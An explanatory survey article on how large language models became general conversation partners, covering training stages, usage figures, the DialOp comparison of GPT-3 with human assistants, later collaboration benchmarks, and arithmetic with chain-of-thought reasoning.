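# Large language models as general-purpose conversation partners: what they can do, where they fail, and how they compare with people

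## How a language model is turned into a general conversation partner

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people exchange messages with such a model. Each is a *dialogue agent*, a system that takes part in a conversation and may also act, for example by searching the web or booking a table. They are also *task-general*, meaning that they will attempt many different tasks from instructions alone, without having been built for each one. A person can ask the same system to plan a holiday or make sense of a tax form.

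Engineers built each earlier dialogue agent for one purpose, usually some form of goal-directed conversation, which aims at an outcome that someone can judge, such as a plan, a booking or a diagnosis. These agents had separate, inspectable components for several tasks that a language model now has to do without such components.

### One restaurant booking, in four parts

Some early dialogue systems followed a fixed graph. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes each node as a question the system could ask and each link leading out of it as a possible answer. Such a system might ask a customer for the area, then the price, then the day. It could not handle a customer who asked in one message for somewhere cheap in the north of town, on Friday, for four people, or who changed an earlier answer, unless the designer had added a path for that.

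Later systems split the work among four parts in a chain. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that centres on the dialogue toolkit Rasa, sets out the chain with restaurant booking among its example tasks. For the customer above it would run roughly as follows (the probabilities and the number of matches are illustrative):

| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
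|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | The customer's sentence | Domain: restaurants; intent: book; price: cheap; area: north; day: Friday; people: 4 |
| State tracker | That form and the conversation so far | Area: north 0.9, centre 0.1; price: cheap 0.97; and so on |
| Policy | The estimated state | Query the database; on finding eleven matches, ask about food |
| Language generation | The action "ask about food" | "What kind of food would you like?" |

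Price, area and the rest are *slots*, blanks in a form that the designers drew up in advance. *State tracking* means keeping an account of a situation up to date. In this design the account is usually a probability distribution over what the customer wants, which is useful when the input comes from a speech recogniser that may have misheard. If the customer later writes that they would prefer the centre, the tracker should move probability from north to centre and leave the price, the day and the party of four unchanged.

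Now suppose the owner of this system wants it to book flights as well. Developers must add blanks for the origin and destination to the form, then collect sentences in which people ask for flights and label each one so that the understanding part can learn to fill those blanks. The policy needs new actions, such as holding a seat, and the generator needs wording for them. The labelled restaurant sentences are of little help with any of this. According to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), developers often train the understanding, tracking and generation parts individually and then train the policy inside the assembled system.

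Even in a system built only for restaurants, the form limits which requests can be handled. An ordinary question, such as whether a restaurant would be manageable for a father with a walking frame, is lost at the first step if the form has no slot for it. Some researchers trained the understanding component to recognise requests outside the system's scope, so that the system could at least say it couldn't help. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) describes the chain as a series of independently trained models, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Later components have only the form to work from, so if the area is misread, the system searches the wrong part of town.

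Researchers also tried replacing the separate parts with a single model that learned to produce the reply directly from the conversation and a database. These end-to-end systems spared designers from building each part, but they still needed example dialogues and a database for their particular task. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* cited work suggesting that an explicit state tracker could still help such models, so training on whole dialogues evidently did not fully replace what the tracker did.

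### Four stages of training

The approach that displaced the pipeline starts with *pretraining*, which involves no dialogue task. Software cuts text from the web, books and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that did follow more probable. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Keeping the penalty low over hundreds of billions of tokens or more takes more than grammar, and it helps if the network has also learned facts, how arguments usually proceed, and how to tell which character in a novel is speaking.

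OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. Given three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth sentence without one, it would often supply the missing translation. This made GPT-3 a rough general-purpose system, but it was awkward to use because a pretrained model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. After the question "Can anyone recommend a cheap restaurant in the north of town?", the model is also quite likely to produce a second forum post asking about hotels.

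*Fine-tuning on example conversations* makes an answer the likely continuation of a request. The training objective stays the same, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies. For InstructGPT, the successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI described in early 2022, contractors wrote many of these replies, and the training set had about 13,000 requests. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. This method is limited to teaching imitation. Every example needs a person who can write a good reply, and the model gets no signal about which of two passable replies is better.

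*Training on human preferences* supplies that signal, since people find it easier to compare replies than to write them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same request. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The chat model next writes replies of its own, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring replies more probable. For a request x and a reply y, the quantity to maximise is approximately

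r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

where p is the probability of the reply under the model in training, p₀ its probability under the fine-tuned model from the previous stage, and β a number that the developers choose. The subtracted term is a leash. The reward model is only an estimate of human taste, and without the leash the training tends to find strange text that scores well and that no person would like.

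Preference training had a large effect. OpenAI's contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. But people who rank single replies are likely to favour the one that looks most complete, even when a short clarifying question would have served the user better a few messages later. Preference training also appears to reduce *grounding acts*, the acknowledgements, checks and requests for clarification that conversation partners use to establish what they both know.

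*Training on tasks with checkable answers* needs no human judge. The tasks are mostly mathematics problems with known results and programming exercises with automated tests. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described the method in January 2025 when it released its model R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, before rescaling. An experimental version went straight from pretraining to this stage, and its score on an American competition exam for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

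How much of this training can carry over to conversation depends on what a program can grade. When a model books a restaurant table, a program can easily check whether the database ends up with a table for four on Friday. It is much harder for the program to check whether the customer welcomed a question about food, or would have taken Saturday if asked. Mathematics problems and coding exercises also tend to be *single-turn* tasks, which arrive complete in one message, or *turn*. A *multi-turn* task spreads the same information over several turns. Models trained heavily on single-turn tasks may well be better at those than at multi-turn ones.

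The four stages are still a fair outline of how a text predictor becomes a conversation partner, though their order and mixture vary, and other models now do some of the judging that people once did. Laboratories also publish far less about their training methods than they did in 2022.

### What the model receives at each turn

Each time the user sends a message, the chat software assembles the whole conversation into one long text. The text begins with *system instructions* from the company that runs the service, which might tell the model that it works for a restaurant group and must not promise discounts. The messages follow in order, each after a marker that gives the speaker's role. After the newest message, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text as it did in pretraining, predicting one token at a time and adding each to the text,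 until it produces a marker that ends the turn. Fine-tuning has taught it this layout, so it writes a reply after the assistant's marker rather than more of the user's message.

The *context* is the text that a model can read when it writes its next message, including the conversation so far. The model has only this text and its parameters to work from, and the parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people chat. Suppose a customer asks for a booking "for four people" and a few messages later writes "make it five". The model can connect "it" with the size of the party because the earlier request is still in the context. If the software sent only the newest message, the model could not tell what "it" referred to.

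This working memory differs from the pipeline's state tracker, which replaces the four with a five when the user says "five". In a context, both numbers remain in the text, and each time the model writes, it has to work out which one still holds. This is easy with one correction, but it takes real reasoning with a dozen requirements, some of them withdrawn and one of those later restored. There is also no form in which an engineer could look up the current answer.

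The context also has a maximum length. For recent models this is often hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than most conversations need, but long projects do reach it. The software then drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, and the model can no longer use any details left out. Some products add a *memory store*, a file outside the model where software saves notes, such as the fact that this customer's father uses a walking frame. In a later conversation, the software copies the notes that seem relevant into the context. Any note it misses has no effect on the reply.

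### Chains of thought, tools and simulated users

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Google researchers showed in 2022 that large models solved more word problems when the examples in the context included worked steps. This helps partly because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more computation. A written subtotal also stays in the context, where the model can use it in later steps. A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write such steps before it answers, largely through the checkable tasks described above. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first in wide use. Many services let the user or developer choose how much reasoning the model does. The same model can score very differently at low and high settings, so a test result is hard to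 interpret without the setting.

*Tool use* lets the model act through other software. A developer describes a tool in the context, for instance a search for available restaurant tables that takes an area, a price, a day and a number of people. To use it, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The pipeline's database query worked in much the same way, but adding a new task now takes less work. To add flights, the developer writes a description of a flight search, and nobody has to label sentences or retrain a tracker. The remaining work is writing instructions that cover the awkward cases and testing whether the model follows them.

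Testing a dialogue agent requires conversations, and conversations with people are slow and expensive to arrange. Developers and researchers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a program, usually another language model, that plays the human's part. It gets instructions that the agent can't see, such as to book a table for four on Friday, or on Saturday if necessary. The two chat until one of them finishes, and the tester then checks the outcome. A thousand such conversations can run overnight, but how closely simulated users resemble people is an open question.

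### From GPT-3 to more than a billion users

OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3 through a programming interface in 2020 and made InstructGPT models the default there in January 2022. Few people outside the industry noticed either step. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, used a close relative of InstructGPT. It was new mostly in having a conversational format and being free for anyone to try.

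*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* gave 900 million weekly users for early 2026, up from some 200 million a year and a half before. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. The company had announced 50 million subscribers in February, but the two subscriber figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one left out business plans, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

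Chatterji and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff, produced the best-known account of what people do with ChatGPT by running an automated classifier over a large sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while programming and self-expression each made up a small share. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, although the number of work messages also increased. Writing was the most common use for work.

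OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by the user's purpose, which can be *asking* for information or clarification, *doing* (requesting an output or a completed task), or *expressing* a view or feeling without wanting anything back. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as they are elsewhere, while asking is still the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This is decent evidence that users treat the system as general-purpose, though the sample leaves out anyone who sent nothing for the first 28 days. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other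 than English, so English-only tests of conversational ability don't cover the languages these users mainly write in.

These numbers cover only personal accounts. They exclude company plans and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they understate use at work, and some of the apparent shift towards personal use may be office work moving to other products. The numbers also come from the company that sells the service. A later work with the same title as the study by Chatterji and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), criticises this reliance on company data and examines individual conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gig work shapes the work-related use in its data, and its estimates apply to its participants, not to the populations of those countries.

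Claude's users look somewhat different. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced and found that 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. When people wrote a blog post or an article with Claude in the chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session for the same sort of text had one human prompt.

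The same piece of writing can come out of a long conversation or a single instruction, and which one a person uses seems to depend a good deal on the product they open. Anthropic reports that a growing share of Claude sessions are long-running, delegated tasks. But conversation is still part of higher-paid work. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those that matched the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those that matched the worst-paid third.

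In the newest products, the assistant can start the conversation. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants called dots that take on ongoing responsibilities. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves, perhaps with a single word.

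## Conversation as joint decision-making, and an early comparison with human assistants

A user can approve a refund with one word because the assistant already has the old price, the new price and the shop's policy. It is harder to plan a holiday with so little conversation. The assistant can search every hotel and fare, but only the user knows that she would give up a sea view to avoid an early start, and she may not think to mention it until someone offers her a 5 a.m. flight.

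In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) built a formal model of conversations like this one, which they call *decision-oriented dialogues*. They compared GPT-3 with human assistants by measuring how close the final decision came to the best one available, whereas earlier tests of dialogue agents usually recorded only whether the system had completed its task.

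### The reward for a decision and the cost of talking

The participants face a situation, W, which stays the same while they talk. Each of them sees only part of it. They exchange messages in ordinary language until one of them proposes a decision and all the others accept it. Their shared aim is to find

max over W′ and m of [ R_θ(W′) − Σₜ C(mₜ) ]

W′ is the decision, m is the series of messages, and mₜ is the t-th message. C(mₜ) is the time or effort that message takes. R_θ(W′) is the reward for the decision, which depends on the preferences θ, such as how much a traveller minds paying more. Everyone receives the same reward, so nobody gains by bluffing.

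Lin and colleagues treat the situation, W, as a set of items with links between them, and a decision as a selection from W. Each item and each link has a weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the items and links in the decision. When two friends choose flights, the items are the flights. A flight has a lower weight if it costs more or would make the traveller miss meetings, and the link between two flights has a higher weight if they land at about the same time. Standard optimisation software could solve most such problems given all the weights, but different people know different weights, or a person knows some and a database holds the rest.

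In a small example, two conference chairs must assign each of two papers to one reviewer, and scores measure how well each reviewer suits each paper.

| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Who knows the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 6 | First chair |
| Bob | 7 | 1 | Second chair |

If the first chair gives Alice her best paper, Bob gets paper 2 and the total is 8 + 1 = 9. If the chairs pool what they know, they will see that Alice loses little by moving to paper 2, while Bob is a very poor match for it, and the total becomes 6 + 7 = 13. Suppose this takes one message from each chair, and each message subtracts c from the total. The result is then 13 − 2c, which is higher than 9 as long as c is less than 2.

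The second chair, acting alone, would have given Bob paper 1 and reached 13 by luck. If Alice had scored 8 and 1, the same choice would have totalled 8, one point less than the alternative. To keep such luck from deciding the results, Lin and colleagues discarded any randomly generated game in which pooling the information improved on what either chair could achieve alone by less than a quarter.

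They also hid the scale of the scores, since real chairs don't describe fit with exact scores. The software multiplied everything each chair saw by a secret constant. The first chair might see 16 and 12 for Alice, and the second 35 and 5 for Bob, so sharing the raw numbers would be misleading. The proportions stay the same: Alice is three-quarters as good a fit for paper 2 as for paper 1, and Bob is a seventh as good. The chairs can still say "Alice would be fine on either, but please don't give Bob paper 2", which is usually enough to decide well, but not always. If Alice's true scores were 80 and 60, the proportions would be the same, but she should stay on paper 1.

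### Three tasks and 409 human conversations

The full version of this game, called Assignment, has eight reviewers and eight papers. Each chair sees any given score with a probability of 0.4, so about a third of the scores are hidden from both chairs. The chairs have equal roles, and either can make a proposal.

In Planning, an assistant helps a user choose three places to visit in a city. The assistant can search a database of 39 sites with their prices, locations and features. The user has up to ten preferences, described in words with a rough strength, always including a budget and a dislike of long journeys. Whenever the assistant proposes an itinerary, the user sees how it scores and why. This imitates how people often know how they feel about a plan once they see it, even if they couldn't have listed their wishes beforehand. Later researchers have kept this feature. In *Let's Have a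 Conversation* (2026), a simulated decision-maker can check the value of any proposed school schedule but expresses its wishes only as a person would, for example by raising a worry about after-school programmes.

In Mediation, two travellers want to reach the same city at about the same time, and each has 30 possible flights. They can talk only to the assistant, in separate chats. The assistant sees both lists of flights and both work calendars, but not the private appointments, and doesn't know which meetings matter. In one conversation between people, a traveller described a clashing meeting as "pretty important" but took the flight anyway because it cost $50 and would land closer to the friend's arrival time, a trade-off the assistant could not have learned from a list of preferences drawn up in advance.

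Lin and colleagues released software for all three tasks under the name DialOp and collected 409 dialogues between people.

| Task | Average share of the maximum reward | Messages per dialogue | Words per dialogue | Proposals per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | about 90% | 18.4 | 169 | 1.7 |
| Planning | about 90% | 9.0 | 142 | 3.0 |
| Mediation | nearly 100% | 10.9 | 119 | 2.8 |

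The reward in this table does not include a penalty for sending messages. The formula has a term for one, but the experiments did not apply it, and conversation length appears as a separate measurement.

The human players had passed a screening survey, earned a bonus of up to $2 for decisions near the optimum, and returned for further rounds if the researchers judged them cooperative. A program had invented the preferences they acted out, which made exact scoring possible. Their scores are therefore a fair measure of how well attentive people can do on these puzzles, but probably overstate how well people in general would do.

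### GPT-3 as the assistant

The comparison used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that was trained to follow instructions and predates reasoning models. The researchers put one or two of the human dialogues into its context as examples, and for Planning they added short written "think" steps to those examples. Thirteen students and contractors then held 77 dialogues with the model, which acted as the assistant.

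The conversations with GPT-3 were longer than those between people and, on average, ended in worse decisions. The difference in length is an underestimate, because the model often got stuck repeating much the same proposal, and the researchers told participants in that position to accept the best offer they could get. Without that instruction, some of these conversations might have gone on much longer.

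Lin and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the kinds of message each side sent. They had GPT-4 label every message as sharing information, asking for it, agreeing, explaining and so on. In a sample of 106 messages, its labels matched a person's 88% of the time. The mix was much the same with GPT-3 as with a human assistant. GPT-3 asked questions and made proposals about as often as people did, so the problem lay in what the messages contained.

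### What happens when the model talks to itself

Because conversations with people were expensive and, by the researchers' account, frustrating for the participants, the study also used *self-play*, in which one copy of the model plays the assistant and another plays the user. Scores fell further and dialogues grew even longer. Self-play is a harder test because the model must also be a sensible user, volunteering relevant information and rejecting poor proposals. The drop also suggests that the human participants had been helping the model, for instance by bringing up relevant facts unasked or steering the conversation back on course.

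A model can score poorly in self-play because it fails to ask, fails to tell, misunderstands, or chooses badly at the end. *Prompted self-play* helps to separate these causes. The researchers took a finished conversation between two people, kept the first half, and had two copies of the model complete it. They repeated this with the first three-quarters, and then with everything except the final proposal. In that last version, the people have already done all the asking and telling, so a poor score can't be due to bad questions from the model. The model only has to read the conversation, combine it with the information it was given at the start, and make the best choice.

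In Planning, the model did better when it had more of the human conversation, so it could use at least some of what people had said. Even with the entire conversation, it fell well short of the people's own decisions. In Mediation, it scored well above random proposals but gained nothing from extra human dialogue. In Assignment, it failed in every version, including the one where only the final proposal was missing.

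The Assignment result is worse than it looks. In one of the published human dialogues, the two chairs had agreed on five of the eight pairings before anyone made the formal proposal, so the model could have copied much of the answer. It would have had to work out which pairings still held, because the chairs had moved some reviewers between papers. They gave a reviewer named Joseph one paper, moved him to a second, then moved him back when they remembered why they had wanted him on the first. Another reviewer, Ethan, also changed papers. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure in Assignment to the last calculation, which matches reviewers to papers. But losing track of what the chairs had agreed could have produced the same score, and the experiment doesn't show which was the cause.

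### How the conversations went wrong

In the transcripts, GPT-3 mostly asked questions like "Do you have any other preferences?", and the answers seldom narrowed the choice. Its new proposals often just added one more site to the previous list and scored no better. Human assistants used both questions and proposals to rule out options, a difference that the message counts did not capture.

The model also used its search tool badly. When a user asked to visit a museum, it searched for museums and then proposed an itinerary containing only the search results. In Mediation, it offered flights that did not exist.

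The model often frustrated participants by ignoring what they told it. For example, one participant said that Friday flights were impossible, but such requests had no effect even when people repeated them. The model would also agree to one plan and then formally propose another. When planning for two travellers, it sometimes proposed a joint plan after asking only one of them what they wanted.

Lin and colleagues were not surprised by the aimless questions, because nobody had trained these models to pursue a good outcome over a whole conversation. Some researchers now train models to do this. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that gives each member of a team part of a table of ratings, much as in Assignment, and has the team discuss which option is best. Each member also privately reports its choice and the totals it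 calculates from the ratings it now has. A program can use these answers to score who passed on useful information and who used it, and training updates the model on those scores.

Lin and colleagues tied their tasks to four weaknesses that other researchers had already documented in language models: mathematical reasoning, explicit state tracking, pragmatics (how context gives an utterance meaning beyond its literal words) and theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants or intends). The matching requires arithmetic, and following Joseph's moves requires state tracking. Pragmatics comes in when one chair calls a reviewer "middling" for a paper and the other has to judge what that means on a scale neither can see. Theory of mind matters throughout, because every useful message depends on a guess about what the partner doesn't know yet. But the link between the tasks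 and these weaknesses is an interpretation. The experiments did not measure the four abilities separately, so they can't show how much each contributed.

The four have improved unevenly since then. Models are now far better at mathematics, but results on theory of mind are more mixed, at least for models from 2025. *DialToM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 identified speakers' mental states correctly in more than 93% of cases, but was right only about 15% to 17% of the time when it had to use such states to predict where a conversation would go. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 80% to 87% of the same predictions.

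### Similar tasks with models from 2025 and 2026

The GPT-3 scores are out of date, and results for recent models on the three original tasks are hard to find. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted Planning and Mediation into 250 navigation and 150 ticket-ordering problems. They also changed the rules, for example by giving the user a 50% chance of adding a new wish after each proposal, so their scores can't be compared with the old ones. Better evidence comes from new tests that also split information between the participants.

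*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model worked first with the whole map, then with two half-complete copies that together showed everything, and finally in conversation with a copy of itself, with one incomplete map each. The second condition is a control that tests whether a model can combine the two maps without having to talk to anyone. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two maps than with one. Nearly all did worse once they had to talk, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone. Having to combine two maps therefore accounts for some of the loss, but for most models the conversation itself caused trouble.

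*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models work together better when they can talk over more turns. It gave pairs of models a fixed allowance of 128 tokens each, divided into 2 to 16 turns. In one game, one player describes a photograph and the other picks it out of a set. In principle, extra turns should never hurt, since the players can spread the same message over several of them, and they should help by letting each player react to the other. But as turns were added, performance stayed mostly flat for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the other models tested, and it fell in the picture games. The players tended to stop too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it had 16 available for the photographs.

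This is also one of the few later tests with human results to compare with the models'. In an earlier study, people playing a spoken version of the photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models, using about 60 words between them. Their game was harder in that they had more pictures to choose from, but easier in that they had no limit on turns or words and never had to consider that no picture matched. Eisenstein and colleagues call the comparison rough, which seems right, though it agrees with the DialOp results.

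Some of the trouble may lie in what the partners tell each other. A bare proposal, such as "I'd go left", doesn't show how sure the speaker is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to show how much information can be lost this way. Suppose Ann's evidence makes "yes" 70% likely to be right, and Ben has a piece of evidence against it that lowers the figure to 55%. If they exchange only their preferred answers, both say yes, and Ann learns nothing from Ben's answer. But she has another piece of evidence whose meaning depends on Ben's, and together the two would lower the figure to 45%, making "no" the better answer. She would have known this if Ben had said "55%". With the weights that Shi and colleagues chose, exchanging bare answers leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

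Asking language models to state probabilities did not fix this by itself. On the maze task, the models' raw probabilities were often no more useful to their partners than just being told which move the model chose. They became useful once the researchers had adjusted them against actual outcomes, so that moves rated at 70% turned out right about 70% of the time.

### Finding the answer and not using it

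The closest successor to DialOp is a set of 180 problems, divided into three tasks, from *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In two of the tasks, a pair of agents plans a menu. One gives all the information in numbers, and the other describes guests' tastes partly in words. In the third, a leader and two workers divide up jobs under limits on resources that no single agent can see in full. All the agents in a conversation run on the same model and have at most six rounds. For comparison, a single agent receives all the information and decides at once. A decision that breaks a constraint, such as a menu that needs missing ingredients, scores zero.

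The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward, achieved without outside tools. In each pair, the first number is for agents in conversation and the second is for the single agent.

| Model | Menu, numbers | Menu, descriptions | Dividing up jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
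| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |

The stronger models have nearly solved the easiest task. GPT-5.1 scored 56 on the descriptive menus, but only 60% of its conversations produced a valid menu. If the rest count as zero, the valid menus averaged about 93, so the low score came mostly from conversations that produced no valid menu. Similarly, in the numerical task, GPT-4.1-mini could plan a menu nearly perfectly alone but produced a valid one in only 13% of conversations.

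All these models had their internal reasoning switched off, although the prompts asked for some written thinking, so the results are best read as a lower bound on what such models could do. There is also no human baseline.

Conversation sometimes helped. GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini divided up jobs slightly better in conversation than alone. When Wang and colleagues gave every agent full information and let them discuss the problem, all four models in the table beat their single-agent scores, with GPT-5.1 reaching 96. Discussion gave the models a chance to catch mistakes and more text in which to work through the problem. The extra text may matter a good deal with internal reasoning turned off.

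Lin and colleagues had hoped that tools would take over the final calculation, which GPT-3 failed at even when given a whole human conversation. Wang and colleagues supplied a solver that computes the best plan from whatever an agent currently believes about the situation. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2's score in dividing up jobs rose from 53 to 81. GPT-5.1 scored 76 with the solver, slightly worse than without it. The solver's last plan in GPT-5.1's conversations would have earned 97 on average, so the model's beliefs about the situation were nearly correct by the end. But GPT-5.1 then did its own calculation, and its final decision did not match the solver's plan in any of the 60 problems.

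## Mathematical reasoning, alone and inside a conversation

The chat models of 2022 could slip on calculations far simpler than the one that caught out GPT-5.1. Suppose a conference organiser writes that 1248 guests will each eat three meals at $17, that she has already paid $6352, and that she wants to know what she still owes. On paper this takes three lines:

- 1248 × 3 = 3744 meals
- 3744 × 17 = 63648 dollars
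- 63648 − 6352 = 57296 dollars

### Why a short sum was hard

Computation per token is limited because the model is a transformer, a type of network that passes every token through the same number of layers. A model that answers the organiser immediately has to start with something like "572", the first digits of the result. Those digits depend on both multiplications and the subtraction, so the model has to do all three in one pass through the layers, without writing down 3744 to use later.

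*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ if it answers at once. These are problems that a logic circuit of fixed depth can solve, and such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. If the transformer first writes T intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that a circuit with T components can. The theorem is about problems that keep getting longer, so it doesn't rule out doing three operations without intermediate steps. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters.

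A small experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) fits the theory well. The researchers trained small transformers on a task similar to tracking a deck of cards through a long series of shuffles. With written steps, the networks were right every time at every length tested. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to chance.

Early models also received numbers in awkward pieces. The software for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. It cut 63648 into 636 and 48, and 6352 into 635 and 2. The pieces 636 and 635 differ by only 1, but here they stand for 63,600 and 6,350.

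Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how the way numbers are split into tokens affects arithmetic. They had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas, which makes the tokens match the three-digit groups people use, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Using "#" instead of commas worked about as well, so the gain didn't come from commas being familiar.

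GPT-3.5 did worst at addition when the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, getting only about 8% of these problems right when the numbers were written without separators. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, while the number of carries made no clear difference. This looks more like a faulty procedure than guessing. The problem largely went away when examples in the model's context showed it how to copy out the numbers with separators before adding them.

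### From 5% to worked solutions

Two collections of problems from 2021 show how weak models were at mathematics then. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, 8,500 school problems much like the organiser's, each needing two to eight steps. They thought a bright middle-school pupil should solve all of them. A GPT-3-type model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% after fine-tuning on worked solutions and 5.2% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

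*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 harder problems from American school competitions. The models it tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator, and scored between 40% and 90%. One of the two who reached 90%, a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, lost marks only through arithmetic slips.

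Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K if size were the only thing that changed. On the same assumption, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that 40% on MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. Both groups correctly concluded that the field needed better methods.

Having models write out a solution before answering eventually became one of those methods, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell. A year later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the context of much larger models. The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest GPT-3 model solved.

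| Problems | Answer at once | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| Several operations | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Writing out steps did not help on problems with a single operation but nearly tripled the score on those with several, as one would expect if the models had lacked room for intermediate results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly reports gains only on tasks that seem to require a long sequence of dependent steps. Small models in the 2022 study gained little or got worse because the steps they wrote were fluent but made no sense. This may be why writing out steps had failed on MATH, where most of the models were small.

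Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. When models wrote a row of dots before the answer, they did no better than when they answered at once. Putting the worked steps after the answer didn't help either. The gain evidently depended on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer.

Using software to redo all the arithmetic in GPT-3's written steps raised its GSM8K score only from 46.9% to 49.6%. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by another model, Google's LaMDA, and judged that just over half contained serious errors of understanding or coherence. When one of the smaller versions of PaLM, also from Google, was asked how many six-inch pieces can be cut from a four-foot wire, it correctly multiplied four by six to get 24, but the right answer is eight.

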